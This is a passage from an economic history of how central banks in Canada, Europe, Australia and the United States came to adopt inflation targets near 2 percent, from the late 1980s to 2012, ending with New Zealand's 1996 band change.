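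In January 1988, about ten weeks before Roger Douglas's television interview, the Bank of Canada's governor, John Crow, argued in a lecture at the University of Alberta that monetary policy should aim directly at price stability. He did not say what rate of inflation that meant. If a central bank tolerated 4 percent inflation and a shock pushed it to 5, he argued, people would expect the bank to tolerate 5 as well, so a high but steady rate was unrealistic. Crow was scornful of numerical targets at this stage. *Part V. Canada* (1997), a chapter in a New York Fed study of inflation targeting, quotes a 1989 speech in which he exclaimed "Some target!" and complained that the target people suggested was nearly always the current rate of inflation.

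According to Works in Progress, the finance minister, Michael Wilson, directed Crow to develop targets for reducing inflation, and Crow later called this directive the proximate cause of the targets. The Bank had probably been waiting for a government that would back it in public. Wilson and Crow announced the targets together on 26 February 1991, the day of the federal budget.

The timing of Canada's targets had to do with a new goods and services tax, which took effect at the start of 1991. Officials expected it to add about 1.25 percent to consumer prices, and they also feared another rise in oil prices. Inflation had been 4.2 percent in the last quarter of 1990 and went above 6 percent once the tax was in place. If unions and firms took the jump for a new trend, they would build it into wages. Lenders were already demanding high long-term interest rates because of the government's growing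 debt and two decades of inflation. A published path for inflation gave everyone a figure to plan on that excluded the tax's effect. The recession that began in 1990 also helped, because it was already pulling inflation down and made the targets look attainable.

Crow and Wilson set the first target twenty-two months ahead because the Bank estimated that its policy took six to eight quarters to work. After that, the target fell by half a percentage point every eighteen months. The Bank set the targets for the full consumer price index, which Canadians knew best and the statistical office almost never revised, but it used an index without food and energy for its daily decisions. The targets had a band of 1 percentage point on either side. The Bank's research suggested that it needed a wider band, but officials feared that this would send the wrong message.

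Canada planned to lower its target below 2 percent. In its announcement, the Bank of Canada (1991) promised further reductions after 1995 "until price stability is achieved". It said research so far put price stability "clearly below 2 per cent", but postponed a more exact definition until it had more evidence. If the target had kept falling at the same pace, it would have reached 1 percent by the end of 1998. The announcement and the accompanying technical note contain no argument for stopping at 2 percent. Measurement bias would not have justified it either, since the Bank later estimated that the Canadian index overstated inflation by at most half a point.

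Other central bankers were critical when Crow met them at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel in March 1991. John Murray, a former deputy governor of the Bank of Canada, summed up the mood as disbelief that a prudent central bank would "risk its reputation by accepting such an uncertain and explicit mandate". Their doubts had some basis. In simulations of future inflation, the range expected to contain the result 65 percent of the time extended well beyond the target band, so the chance of landing inside the band was below 65 percent.

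Canada undershot its first inflation target. Inflation fell to 1.5 percent in 1992, when the bottom of the band was 2 percent, and stayed below the band until early 1993. The critics in Basel had worried about credibility, but credibility probably had little to do with this result. Charles Freedman, a deputy governor, noted that an ordinary equation linking inflation to slack in the economy roughly predicted the fall without assuming that expectations had changed. Inflation later stopped falling even though the slack persisted, and *Part V. Canada* suggests that people had by then started to believe in the 2 percent target.

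Canada's decision to stay at 2 percent came out of a political disagreement. In late 1993, a few months before Crow's term ended, a Liberal government replaced the Conservatives. Crow still wanted to bring inflation clearly below 2 percent after 1995, but the new finance minister wanted to stay at 2. Because they could not agree, Crow was not reappointed. The new governor, Gordon Thiessen, joined the government in extending the range of 1 to 3 percent to the end of 1998. Freedman explained the extension by saying that Canada had little recent experience of such low inflation and that people needed time to adjust to it. Neither reason justifies staying at 2 percent permanently, and the Bank stated that it did not regard the range as price stability.

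In 1998 the Bank and the government postponed the question again. Carter and colleagues report that inflation had by then averaged 1.5 percent since late 1992, which was closer to what Crow had wanted than to the official midpoint. The Bank and the government continued to present Canada's 2 percent target as a stage on the way to price stability until 2001, and it became permanent mainly because nobody settled what should come after it.

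### Britain, Sweden, Finland and Australia

Britain, Sweden and Finland adopted inflation targets because they had lost their previous anchor, an exchange rate tied to other European currencies. Britain had belonged to the Exchange Rate Mechanism, in which European governments kept their currencies within agreed margins of one another. Sweden and Finland were outside it and had tied their currencies to a basket of European ones, although Works in Progress places them in the mechanism.

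These pegs tied interest rates in all three countries to those of the strongest currency, the German mark. Reunification had set off a spending boom in Germany, and West German inflation rose above 4 percent in the second half of 1991. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, kept interest rates high to bring inflation down. Britain, Sweden and Finland were in recession and needed lower rates, so currency traders doubted that the three countries would keep matching Germany's. Finland let its currency float on 8 September 1992. On 16 September the British government announced two interest rate increases, from 10 to 12 and then to 15 percent, and left the mechanism that evening. On the same day Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, raised its overnight rate to 500 percent. Sweden kept its peg until 19 November.

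Falling currencies gave people good reason to expect more inflation, and governments had just lost the pegs that backed their promises to keep it low. A new peg would have invited another attack. Money targets had a poor reputation, especially in Britain, after being missed in the 1970s and 1980s. An inflation target required no foreign currency reserves and no new law. Britain's finance minister, Norman Lamont, announced the range of 1 to 4 percent about three weeks after sterling left the mechanism, aiming to be in the lower part of it by the end of that Parliament. The Riksbank announced its 2 percent target about two months after the krona floated.

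With so little time, neither Canada nor Britain can have done much new research on the best rate of inflation. They also adopted targets in different forms. Lamont's range applied immediately, while Canada had given itself almost two years to meet its target. British ministers continued to set interest rates until 1997, so Britain adopted a published target without the kind of independent central bank that New Zealand had created to pursue one.

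Australia had neither a peg nor a crisis, but it shared the older problem that money growth had failed as a guide. The "nagging question", according to a Reserve Bank of Australia paper quoted in Works in Progress, was "with what is such an objective to be replaced?" Australia brought inflation down before it had an answer, so the target it adopted in 1993 was meant to keep inflation low. The commitment was mild. Inflation was to average 2 to 3 percent over the medium term, which left room for individual years outside that range. New Zealand's original band lay entirely at or below the bottom of Australia's.

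### The Bundesbank's 2 percent

The Bundesbank wrote down 2 percent as the inflation it could accept before any of these countries did. It used the figure in December 1984, more than three years before Douglas's interview, to help set its target for money growth.

It had announced money targets since December 1974. To set one, it had to decide how fast prices would be allowed to rise. Beyer, Gaspar and colleagues (2013), in *Opting Out of the Great Inflation*, give the formula:

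money growth target = accepted price rise + growth of potential output − trend change in velocity

Potential output is what the economy can produce when it uses its capacity normally. The Bundesbank used this instead of a forecast of actual output because it did not want to steer the business cycle. Velocity was slowly falling, so subtracting its change raised the total. For 1994 the Bundesbank accepted a price rise of 2 percent, expected potential output to grow by 2.5 percent and added 1 point for velocity. The total was 5.5 percent, and the Bundesbank announced a range of 4 to 6 percent.

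Until 1984 it called the first term the "unavoidable" rise in prices. Wage agreements and price lists already contained some inflation, which could only come out gradually, so each year the Bundesbank accepted some of it but less than the current or forecast rate. By the end of 1984 it considered price stability practically achieved and put a fixed medium-term assumption of 2 percent in place of the unavoidable rise. Beyer and colleagues' figures, for selected years, show how this assumption compared with actual inflation:

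| Target year | Price rise built into the money target (percent) | Actual inflation (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 4 to 5 | 4.2 |
| 1980 | 4 | 5.4 |
| 1982 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 1984 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 1985 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 1986 | 2 | −0.2 |
| 1992 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 1996 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 1998 | 1.5 to 2 | 1.0 |

The German figure seems to have started as a description of current inflation and then become a target. Inflation had fallen to a little over 2 percent in 1984, and the Bundesbank took roughly that rate as its standard for the following year, which fits Crow's joke about targets that match the current rate. But the Bundesbank then treated the figure as a norm, which is what Beyer and colleagues call it, and kept it for twelve years, through a year of falling prices and the inflation after reunification.

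The Bundesbank later changed the assumption only once, lowering it to between 1.5 and 2 percent in December 1996 because inflation had already dropped below 2 percent and it expected this to last (Bundesbank 1997). So after 1985 it let the assumption follow inflation down but not up. It kept the same arithmetic, and for 1998 it added growth of just over 2 percent, the new price assumption and 1 point for velocity to arrive at about 5 percent (Bundesbank 1998).

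Whether this amounted to an inflation target depends on what the Bundesbank was really trying to hit. Its official target was money growth, but it missed all four of its targets from 1975 to 1978 and seven of the next twenty. *What Does the Bundesbank Target?*, a statistical study of its interest-rate decisions, finds that forecasts of money growth made very little difference to those decisions once the inflation forecast is held constant. It concludes that the Bundesbank was "much better described as an inflation targeter than as a money targeter". *Part III. German Monetary Targeting* (1997), from the same New York Fed study as the Canadian chapter, describes the German approach as "hybrid".

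Beyer and colleagues give money a larger role. They find that a rule based on money targets fits the Bundesbank's decisions well, and they think the targets disciplined the bank even when it missed them, because it had to explain why in public. One of them, Otmar Issing, sat on the Bundesbank's board in the 1990s and so had a stake in the answer. Their view and the statistical study's can both be partly right, since a bank may ignore money in most of its decisions and still find it useful to have to answer for a money target.

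This dispute matters less for the history of the number. The Bundesbank published its 2 percent, repeated it every year and judged its own policy by it. Outsiders understood it as a target, and a report in The Independent during Hans Tietmeyer's presidency called it the Bundesbank's "long-term target" for inflation. But the Bundesbank had made no commitment to achieve that rate, with consequences for someone if it failed. New Zealand introduced that kind of commitment in 1990.

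There is no sign that New Zealand took its figure from Germany. Its officials cited Douglas's remark and measurement bias to explain their 2 percent ceiling. The two central banks seem to have arrived at 2 percent separately, Germany's as the rate inflation had fallen to and New Zealand's as the upper end of a band around a much lower rate.

### The euro area's "below 2 percent"

The German number had its greatest effect through the European Central Bank (ECB), which took over monetary policy for eleven countries in January 1999. The treaty that created the bank made price stability its main goal but did not define the term. On 13 October 1998 the bank's Governing Council defined it as a yearly rise of less than 2 percent in the Harmonised Index of Consumer Prices, to be maintained over the medium term. That index was the only one that would be comparable across the member countries.

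*A stability-oriented monetary policy strategy for the ESCB* (1998), the press release in which the ECB announced its definition of price stability, justifies the figure only by precedent. Below 2 percent was "very much in line with most current definitions" at the national central banks. The Council also noted that inflation, then about 1 percent, already met the definition.

Issing (2002), in *ECB Watchers conference*, gave a fuller set of reasons, which he presented as considerations the Council had before it in 1998. European central banks had spent the 1990s persuading markets to expect inflation below 2 percent, so that was the "natural goal" for their successor. Price indices might overstate inflation, and inflation too close to zero would leave little room to cut interest rates in a slump. The last two reasons support some inflation above zero, but not 2 percent in particular. Issing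 reported that a recent workshop had not even established whether the euro area's index overstated or understated inflation, and he cited research suggesting that inflation of 1 percent would avoid most of the trouble with the lower bound on interest rates. Precedent is therefore the strongest of his reasons for this particular ceiling.

Much of the ECB's precedent was German. Issing left the Bundesbank's board in May 1998 and joined the ECB's on 1 June, with responsibility for economics and research, according to the note on the author in Issing (2016). The ECB's definition of price stability followed four months later. It was accompanied by a "prominent role" for money and a published reference value for money growth, which would have been familiar to Bundesbank officials. The Bundesbank also had the record of controlling inflation that the new bank needed. Between 1974 and 1989, prices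 rose by 72 percent in Germany and by 181 percent in the United States. Beyer and colleagues see the Bundesbank's success reflected in the ECB's statute.

This evidence is circumstantial, however. The Council referred to national central banks in general and did not name the Bundesbank. Finland and Spain, both founding members of the euro area, had adopted 2 percent inflation targets of their own. In a speech, the ECB (2004) traced the strategy partly to "decades of policy experience" at the national central banks. Finland's target was less than six years old in 1998, so decades of experience must have come mostly from older policies, of which Germany's was the most successful. The safest conclusion is that the ECB adopted a common European standard that the Bundesbank had done the most to establish.

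The Council's 1998 definition did not give a figure for the lower limit, but Issing derived one from the word "increase", which rules out falling prices. In *Twenty Years of the ECB's monetary policy*, a speech from the end of his time as the bank's president, Draghi (2019) described the definition as a range of 0 to 2 percent. New Zealand's supporters could point out that this is the same band as in the country's first Policy Targets Agreement.

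He also rejected the label of inflation targeting because he thought the central banks that used it relied too heavily on a single inflation forecast and gave too little attention to money. The euro area therefore adopted the 2 percent figure without adopting inflation targeting, whereas Britain had adopted inflation targeting in 1992 without that figure.

### How the method and the number travelled

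The best evidence of New Zealand's influence comes from officials in other countries. Mervyn King, who was the Bank of England's chief economist when Britain adopted its target and later became governor, said that conversations with staff of New Zealand's Reserve Bank had "certainly influenced" the idea of an inflation target, but that "the details of implementation were home grown." Crow said the immediate cause in Canada was his minister's directive, although the Bank of Canada also consulted the New Zealanders about their experience. Works in Progress, which reports both statements, concludes that it isn't clear how far New Zealand was responsible.

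King's distinction fits what Britain and Canada did. Britain's range was wider than New Zealand's and extended twice as high. Canada's arrangement looks more like New Zealand's, with a joint announcement by minister and governor, a band 2 points wide and an allowance for the direct effect of indirect taxes. Yet Canada passed no new law, drew up no list of permitted exceptions and aimed for a different rate. Central bank staff passed the method on through their contacts with one another, but neither King nor Crow credited those contacts with the choice of number.

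Canada cannot have been imitating New Zealand's success when it adopted a target, because New Zealand had not yet succeeded. Imitation can better explain Britain's adoption in October 1992. By then, New Zealand's inflation had been inside its target band for most of a year and Canada's had fallen to about 1.5 percent, so British officials looking for an anchor could see two countries with announced targets and low inflation.

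Such an official could not tell whether the targets had caused the fall in inflation. Inflation also fell in countries without targets, as Sherwin conceded, including Australia before 1993. In both Canada and New Zealand, inflation was already under downward pressure when the target was introduced, and in Freedman's equation the recession alone explained most of the Canadian decline. This weakens the case that targets brought inflation down, but it does less to weaken the case that they spread by imitation. Governments can copy a policy that only appears to work, and a government that has just lost its exchange-rate peg may not wait for proof before adopting one.

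The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble and advises them on economic policy, was late to accept inflation targeting. In 1998 an IMF paper listed conditions a country should meet before adopting a target, including a largely independent central bank, the technical capacity to forecast inflation and well-developed financial markets. Most developing countries did not meet them, and the IMF recommended alternatives such as a pegged exchange rate. Chile and Mexico then adopted targets, in 1999 and 2001 according to Works in Progress, with good results. In 2006 two IMF economists concluded from survey evidence that countries did not need to satisfy "a stringent set" of preconditions.

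By then more than twenty countries had inflation targets and none had abandoned them, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, although Finland and Spain had given up their own targets when they joined the euro. The IMF's approval may have encouraged poorer countries to adopt targets later, but it cannot have caused the adoptions of 1991 to 1993. Its advice in 1998 was about whether to have a target, not about choosing 2 percent.

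Central banks may have reasoned independently toward similar targets, but their shared reasoning explains only why nobody chose 0 or 5, not why they settled on 2. Nearly all of them wanted inflation low enough for people to ignore, and several wanted it a little above zero because of measurement bias or the risk of deflation, a general fall in prices. If a calculation had produced the number, different estimates of the bias should have led to different targets. New Zealand's officials put the bias at about 1 point, the Bank of Canada put it at no more than half a point, and Issing could not say whether the euro area had one, yet the figure 2 appeared in all three places. Within the range that the shared reasoning left open, 2 had the advantages of being round and close to the inflation that several countries had at the time.

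Sweden and Finland remain the hardest to explain, because they started at exactly 2 percent and neither Sherwin nor Works in Progress gives their reasons. Both had just spent more than a year trying to hold their currencies steady against a basket in which the German mark had the largest weight, and a country can't do that for long unless its inflation is close to Germany's. They may have adopted the Bundesbank's figure, or Canada's, or just picked the same round number.

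The countries that adopted targets near 2 percent in the 1990s are unlikely to have taken the number from New Zealand. Although New Zealand is credited with originating the 2 percent target, its band had a midpoint of 1 percent until the end of 1996 and 1.5 percent for the rest of the decade.

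## The United States, 1995 to 2012: the Federal Reserve settles on 2 percent

The Federal Reserve announced its inflation target in January 2012, nearly twenty-two years after New Zealand's first Policy Targets Agreement. Its policymakers had privately agreed on about 2 percent in July 1996. Much of the delay came from American law. In 1977 Congress told the Fed to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices, without saying how to weigh one against the other. Anyone who proposed a number for inflation therefore had to explain what would happen to the employment goal, a goal that New Zealand's Parliament had dropped from its central bank law in 1989.

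The Federal Open Market Committee sets American short-term interest rates. The Fed's governors in Washington and the presidents of its twelve regional Reserve Banks all take part in its discussions, but only five of the presidents vote at a time.

### The debate of January 1995

Policymakers had discussed publishing a numerical inflation goal as early as August 1983, according to *A Look Back at the Consensus Statement* (Lacker 2020). Jeffrey Lacker took a side in the later debates as president of the Richmond Fed. In July 1994, with inflation at 2.8 percent, Thomas Melzer of the St. Louis Fed said that if the committee would not announce a target range, it should at least make clear that 3 percent was unacceptable. *The Origins of the 2 Percent Inflation Target* (Wells 2024) reports that other members doubted such a statement could be turned into policy.

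Republicans had just won control of both houses of Congress, and some of them wanted price stability to be the Fed's only goal. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, expected to be asked for the committee's view, so he arranged a debate for the meeting that began on 31 January 1995. He asked Al Broaddus, then president of the Richmond Fed, to argue for an inflation target and Janet Yellen, a governor since the previous August, to argue against one.

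Broaddus wanted the committee to commit in advance to permanently low inflation, a remedy much like the one in Barro and Gordon's model. He also argued that a commitment would give the Fed more freedom in the short run. If it cut interest rates in a slump and inflation rose for a while, people who knew the target would expect inflation to come back down and would not build the increase into wages. Without a target, they might take the same cut as a sign that the Fed had stopped caring about inflation.

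Yellen feared that a committee with a numerical target for inflation but none for employment would come to put inflation first. If the Fed had to follow a rule, she preferred one that responded to both inflation and output, as the Bundesbank's policy seemed to do. Greenspan judged the committee "split down the middle", and it made no decision. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1995) reported both sides of the argument without naming the speakers, and presented inflation targets as a possible replacement for the ranges for money growth.

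### July 1996: Yellen asks for a number

Greenspan returned to the subject eighteen months later, again because Congress might ask him about changing the Fed's goals. Wrightson's *Price Stability*, a page of excerpts from the transcripts, includes the central exchange. Greenspan asked Yellen whether price stability was the right long-term goal. She replied that the law also required maximum employment, and she did not think it clearly required the Fed to choose zero measured inflation if that meant permanently higher unemployment. She then asked him to define price stability, and he gave his usual definition, inflation low enough for people to ignore.

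Yellen asked him to put a number on that. Greenspan answered that it was zero, "if inflation is properly measured". Yellen replied that heading toward 2 percent inflation, "improperly measured", would be a good idea, provided the Fed went slowly and watched what happened.

Jerry Jordan, president of the Cleveland Fed, thought the choice between 2 and 3 percent was silly. He said that over a century it came down to whether a dollar would keep 13 cents of its purchasing power or 7, and that most people would ask why it should lose any. (His second figure was too generous. At 3 percent inflation, about 5 cents would be left.)

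Even so, Broaddus and Yellen agreed that the Fed should keep inflation from rising above its current rate of about 3 percent and bring it down to 2 over time. Most of the committee went along with this, in what Lacker calls a "working consensus". Because inflation was at 3 percent, members who wanted to stop at 2 and members who wanted to continue to zero could both support lowering it to 2, and leave the rest of the argument until then. Canada had settled on 2 percent in much the same way, as a step toward a lower rate.

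Dueker and Fischer (1997), in *The FOMC in 1996*, concluded that the committee had meant to contain inflation near 3 percent that year but not to reduce the underlying rate.

### How far measurement bias goes

Greenspan's answer implies a target equal to the measurement bias in the consumer price index. Eight weeks after the July meeting, central bankers and economists at a conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, discussed estimates of the bias in the American index that ranged from about 0.5 to 2 percentage points a year (Kahn 1996, *Symposium Summary*).

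The best-known estimate of the consumer price index's upward bias is 1.1 percentage points a year, from the Boskin Commission, a group of economists appointed by the Senate Finance Committee to study the index. They attributed about 0.4 points to shoppers switching to cheaper goods, 0.1 to shoppers switching to cheaper stores, and 0.6 to new products and better quality. Their final report appeared in December 1996, five months after the Federal Open Market Committee had settled on 2 percent, so it could support that decision only in hindsight.

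If the Boskin commission's estimate of the bias is right, Greenspan's goal of zero inflation means a measured rate of about 1 percent, the midpoint of New Zealand's original band. Only the highest estimates discussed at Jackson Hole would raise that rate to 2 percent. Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist, argued at the conference that the Fed should bring measured inflation down to the level of the bias within four years. Lawrence Summers, then a senior Treasury official, doubted that the target should include an adjustment for quality, because he thought people cared about the sticker price. Leaving out the commission's 0.6 points for quality and new products would reduce the allowance for bias to about half a point.

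### The wage argument

Yellen's case for stopping at 2 percent depended on how employers set pay. An article from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, reports that she called it a "greasing-the-wheels argument". Her husband, George Akerlof, had just set it out with William Dickens and George Perry in *The Macroeconomics of Low Inflation* (1996). Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, because workers resent that more than a raise that fails to keep up with prices. But in any year some firms are losing business and need cheaper labour. Inflation lets them reduce real wages without reducing anyone's pay in dollars.

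A hypothetical firm has 50 workers, each paid $50,000 a year, and can keep them all only if its real labour costs fall by 2 percent. With no inflation, it can save the required $50,000 by cutting everyone's pay to $49,000 or by laying off one worker. With 2 percent inflation, it can freeze pay instead. A $50,000 salary then buys what about $49,020 bought a year earlier, so the firm gets nearly the whole saving without laying anyone off, provided its own prices also rise by 2 percent. Workers lose about 2 percent of their purchasing power under either the pay cut or the freeze, so the benefit of inflation depends entirely on their accepting a freeze more readily than a cut.

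Akerlof, Dickens and Perry concluded that with zero inflation, so many firms would be in this position that unemployment would be permanently higher. This was a strong claim, because most economists thought the trade-off between inflation and unemployment existed only in the short run.

Feldstein and the Bank of Canada's Charles Freedman replied at Jackson Hole that the evidence was inconclusive. It came mostly from periods of moderate inflation, when firms could nearly always withhold a raise instead of cutting pay. Workers who had lived with stable prices for years might come to accept cuts. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1996), policymakers also thought it very likely that people would adapt to still lower inflation, and noted that rigid wages had not so far held the economy back as inflation fell. Productivity growth also helps. If pay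 elsewhere is rising by 1 percent a year because workers produce more, a firm that freezes wages lowers its pay by 1 percent a year relative to other employers, even when prices are flat.

Researchers have since used payroll records, which are more reliable than workers' own reports of their pay. Elsby and Solon (2019), in *How Prevalent Is Downward Rigidity in Nominal Wages?*, reviewed studies from several countries and found that when inflation was low, typically 15 to 25 percent of workers who stayed in the same job earned less in money terms than a year before. Grigsby, Hurst and Yildirmaz (2021), in *Aggregate Nominal Wage Adjustments*, used the records of the largest American payroll company to separate base pay from bonuses and overtime. They found that only about 2 percent of workers who stayed in their jobs had their base pay cut in a given year.

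Some of the gap between 2 percent and 15 to 25 percent probably reflects what each study counted as pay. Akerlof, Dickens and Perry were right that employers seldom cut base pay. But a firm that can reduce bonuses can save money without layoffs, so rigid base pay does less damage than they feared.

American experience with low inflation supports the same conclusion. Wells reports that core inflation, which excludes food and energy, was mostly between 1 and 2 percent from the mid-1990s until the late 2010s. Unemployment still fell to 3.5 percent by September 2019. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that inflation a little below 2 percent makes unemployment permanently much higher, though it doesn't show what would happen at zero inflation.

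Like measurement bias, the wage argument does not establish 2 percent as the best rate. If the firm in the example needed to cut real pay by 5 percent, a wage freeze would take about two and a half years at 2 percent inflation but only one year at 5 percent. On this argument alone, 5 percent would be better than 2. To find the best rate, the committee would have had to weigh the jobs saved by each extra point of inflation against the harm it does, and estimates of that harm varied widely.

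Feldstein's estimate was among the highest. He calculated that inflation of 2 percent instead of zero cost the United States 1 percent of its national income every year, because the tax system taxes savers on the part of their return that only makes up for inflation. A saver who earns a real return of 2 percent and pays tax at 25 percent loses a quarter of that return when there is no inflation. With 2 percent inflation, the saver earns 4 percent and pays 1 point in tax, which is half of the real return. Not everyone at the conference accepted Feldstein's figure. Someone who did would want zero true inflation, while someone persuaded by Akerlof and his colleagues might want 2 or 3 percent.

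Together, the two arguments gave the committee good reason to reject a measured inflation rate of zero, and nobody in these debates wanted to go back to 5 percent. Choosing 2 percent within those limits was a judgment. Stanley Fischer, an economist who also proposed 2 percent at Jackson Hole, put a range of 1 to 3 percent around it.

### Why the number stayed private

Before the July meeting ended, Greenspan warned the others that if the 2 percent figure got out, it would "create more problems for us than I think any of you might anticipate". The published minutes mention measurement problems and possible wage rigidity, but not the 2 percent figure. Their only comment on the best rate of inflation is that some members considered it "an unsettled issue". The Fed releases each year's transcripts with a five-year lag, according to its *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts* page, so the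 public could not read the July discussion until the early 2000s.

Donald Kohn, who ran the Fed's monetary affairs division and attended the meeting, later gave Wells two explanations. Greenspan did not want to limit his freedom to act, and the committee was unwilling to slow the economy deliberately to bring inflation down from 3 percent to 2. If it announced a 2 percent target while inflation was 2.5 percent, nobody wanted to have to explain why the Fed was not creating the unemployment needed to close the gap.

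The committee preferred to wait, an approach economists call opportunistic disinflation. The central bank keeps inflation from rising, lets the next recession or fall in oil prices bring it down, then holds it at the new level. At Jackson Hole, Kohn said the approach was worth considering but was not official policy. Mervyn King, of the Bank of England, objected that the public might conclude the central bank was really aiming for very low unemployment, which would damage its credibility.

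People also could not plan wages or prices around a secret number, as Roger Douglas had wanted them to do after his television remark. American inflation fell anyway, without a recession caused by the Fed. Like Australia's experience before 1993, this suggests that a central bank can keep inflation low without announcing a target if people already believe it will.

### From 2 percent to 1.5 and back

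The committee did not hold another full discussion of a target until February 2005. By then most of those who spoke favoured announcing one, eight as a range and three as a single figure. Greenspan again raised the political risks and the loss of discretion, and the committee put off a decision.

Meanwhile, the committee's preference had shifted toward 2 percent. Shapiro and Wilson (2019), in *The Evolution of the FOMC's Explicit Inflation Target*, searched the transcripts from 1986 to 2013 and found 58 occasions on which a participant named a preferred inflation rate. The rate was 2 percent in 27 of them and 1.5 percent in 20, but nobody named 2 percent between 2000 and 2006. In March 2007, four participants wanted 1.5 percent, three wanted something between 1.5 and 2, and two wanted 1. Only Frederic Mishkin, an academic economist who had become a governor, wanted 2. By January 2009, seven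 of the ten who named a figure chose 2, and most of those seven had earlier preferred less.

In September 2006 William Poole, president of the St. Louis Fed, told his colleagues that Wall Street economists no longer believed the Fed was aiming for inflation of 1 to 2 percent and thought its real range was 1.5 to 2.5 percent.

The drop from 2 percent in 1996 to 1.5 in the 2000s looks like a tougher policy, but it may mostly reflect a change of price index. The 1996 discussion seems to have been about the consumer price index. The committee's published forecasts used that index, and they put inflation for the year at 3 to 3.25 percent, close to the 3 percent that Broaddus and Yellen agreed to treat as a ceiling. A couple of weeks later Greenspan (1996) also used it when he told Congress about inflation in the first half of the year. From 2000 the Fed's forecasts used the price index for personal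 consumption expenditures (PCE). This index covers more of what households consume, including medical care that employers or the government pay for, and it adjusts faster when shoppers switch to cheaper goods. Shapiro and Wilson note that consumer price inflation generally ran about half a point above PCE inflation. Putting the three goals on the same index changes the story:

| Date | Goal | Price index | Approximate equivalent in consumer prices |
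|---|---|---|---|
| July 1996 | 2 percent | Probably consumer prices | 2 percent |
| 2000 to 2007 | 1.5 percent | Mostly PCE | 2 percent |
| January 2012 | 2 percent | PCE | 2.5 percent |

If this is right, the committee's goal hardly changed between 1996 and 2007, then rose by about half a point as the figure returned to 2 percent. Measurement bias cannot explain the increase, since the PCE index overstates inflation less and needs a smaller allowance. Shapiro and Wilson think the most likely cause was the recession of 2007 to 2009, when inflation dropped and the Fed's interest rate reached its lower bound, though they can't rule out the arrival of new members with different views. In 2003, as a Fed governor, Ben Bernanke had already used the lower bound to argue for a goal of about 2 percent.

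### The announcement of January 2012

Bernanke became chairman in 2006 and wanted a public target. At his confirmation hearing he had called it a "modest bit of additional transparency" and promised to consult Congress first. The committee could not agree on a figure, so he tried to get one indirectly by publishing each participant's inflation forecast for three years ahead. He hoped the forecasts would cluster around a single number, which people could then treat as the goal. In October 2007 they ranged from 1.5 to 2 percent, and a year later from 0.8 to 1.8 percent. The Fed then asked for forecasts five or six years ahead, by which time any shocks should have faded, but these still ranged from 1.5 to 2 percent.

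In early 2009 Bernanke consulted Barney Frank, the Democrat who chaired the House Financial Services Committee. Frank would not support a target for inflation alone in the middle of a recession, because it would look as if the Fed did not care about jobs. Bernanke revived the idea in 2010. By then the worry was falling prices, and a 2 percent target would have signaled that inflation should be expected to rise, but the Fed's policy committee was still divided.

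By November 2011, eleven of the fourteen people in the discussion supported some form of target. According to Lacker, one reason was a proposal to tie future interest rates to a published unemployment figure, which would have been confusing without a published inflation figure. Yellen, who had argued against a target in 1995, led the group that drafted the statement. Charles Plosser, president of the Philadelphia Fed, had provided an earlier draft. In 1996 he had belonged to the Shadow Open Market Committee, a group of outside economists whose *SOMC Policy Statement Summary* that September urged the Fed to reduce inflation to zero.

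On 25 January 2012 the Fed announced that inflation of 2 percent, measured by the yearly change in the PCE price index, was "most consistent over the longer run" with its legal mandate. It offered no calculation to support the figure. It declined to set a matching target for employment, saying that the highest sustainable level depends mainly on factors monetary policy does not control. One governor, Daniel Tarullo, abstained.

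Many participants had earlier preferred a range. Lacker gives two likely reasons for the single figure. Some feared that a range would lead people to think the Fed was equally happy with any rate inside it. The other reason was that inflation was below 2 percent, so a single target of 2 made a stronger case for low interest rates than a range that began at, say, 1.5, regardless of which inflation rate was best in the long run.

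To reassure defenders of the employment goal, Bernanke said the announcement did not change how the Fed made policy. Lacker thinks this may have weakened the announcement, since a central bank that promises to behave as before gives people little reason to change their expectations. The American commitment was also looser than New Zealand's in 1990, because it had no deadline and no contract under which the chairman could be dismissed for missing the target.

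Committee members drew opposite lessons from other countries' experience when they debated whether to adopt a target. Broaddus mentioned in 1995 that other countries were adopting targets. In 2007 Richard Fisher, president of the Dallas Fed, opposed one because he saw no evidence that countries with targets had controlled inflation better than those without. There is less evidence that foreign practice determined the number. In the 2007 discussion Lacker asked for 1 percent, plus or minus 1 point, which is New Zealand's original band, but he got little support. Wells, Lacker, and Shapiro and Wilson all attribute the American figure to arguments within the committee and to the recession, not to a wish to match other central banks.

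The Fed's own publications have helped perpetuate the popular story about New Zealand's target. *The Fed and Inflation*, Pendered's history on the Atlanta Fed's website, states that New Zealand's Parliament set the target at zero to 2 percent in 1989, but that year's Act contains no number.

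## 1996 to 2021: the occasions when targets were changed

The midpoint of New Zealand's inflation band did not become 2 percent until September 2002. In September 2012, eight months after the Federal Reserve announced its own target, New Zealand's Policy Targets Agreement first required the Reserve Bank to focus on that midpoint. Between those dates, Britain, the euro area and Japan also changed their targets or began to. These changes are the most direct evidence of how much harm changing a target does. If people trust a central bank only because its target never changes, their inflation expectations should have become unanchored when it did.

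### New Zealand, 1996: more room at the top

By the mid-1990s the Reserve Bank was struggling to keep inflation inside a band 2 percentage points wide. In June 1995 bad weather raised the price of fruit and vegetables, and inflation rose to 2.2 percent. It then stayed at or slightly above the ceiling for several years. According to McDermott and Williams, the Bank learned that it could probably keep inflation within so narrow a range only by making the rest of the economy undesirably volatile. This volatility affected exporters most. Haworth and colleagues report that the New Zealand dollar rose by more than 30 percent against the American dollar between 1993 and 1997, and farmers complained that the rise was ruining them.

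New Zealand First, a small party, campaigned in the 1996 election for material changes to monetary policy, and the National Party needed its support to form a coalition. Reddell recalls in *Revisiting 1996* that the party won a higher ceiling and some new wording about how stable prices help growth and employment. The agreement signed that December set the new band at 0 to 3 percent.

The midpoint rose from 1 to 1.5 percent as a by-product of widening the band, and neither Brash nor Michael Cullen, then Labour's finance spokesman, argued that 1.5 percent was a better rate of inflation than 1. Cullen had wanted a band of minus 1 to 3 percent, which would have kept the midpoint at 1. In *Don't change the Policy Targets Agreement*, Brash (2002) explained that he opposed this because no central bank would be comfortable with negative inflation. He accepted 0 to 3 because the old band was perhaps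 too narrow for a small economy exposed to the weather and to overseas markets.

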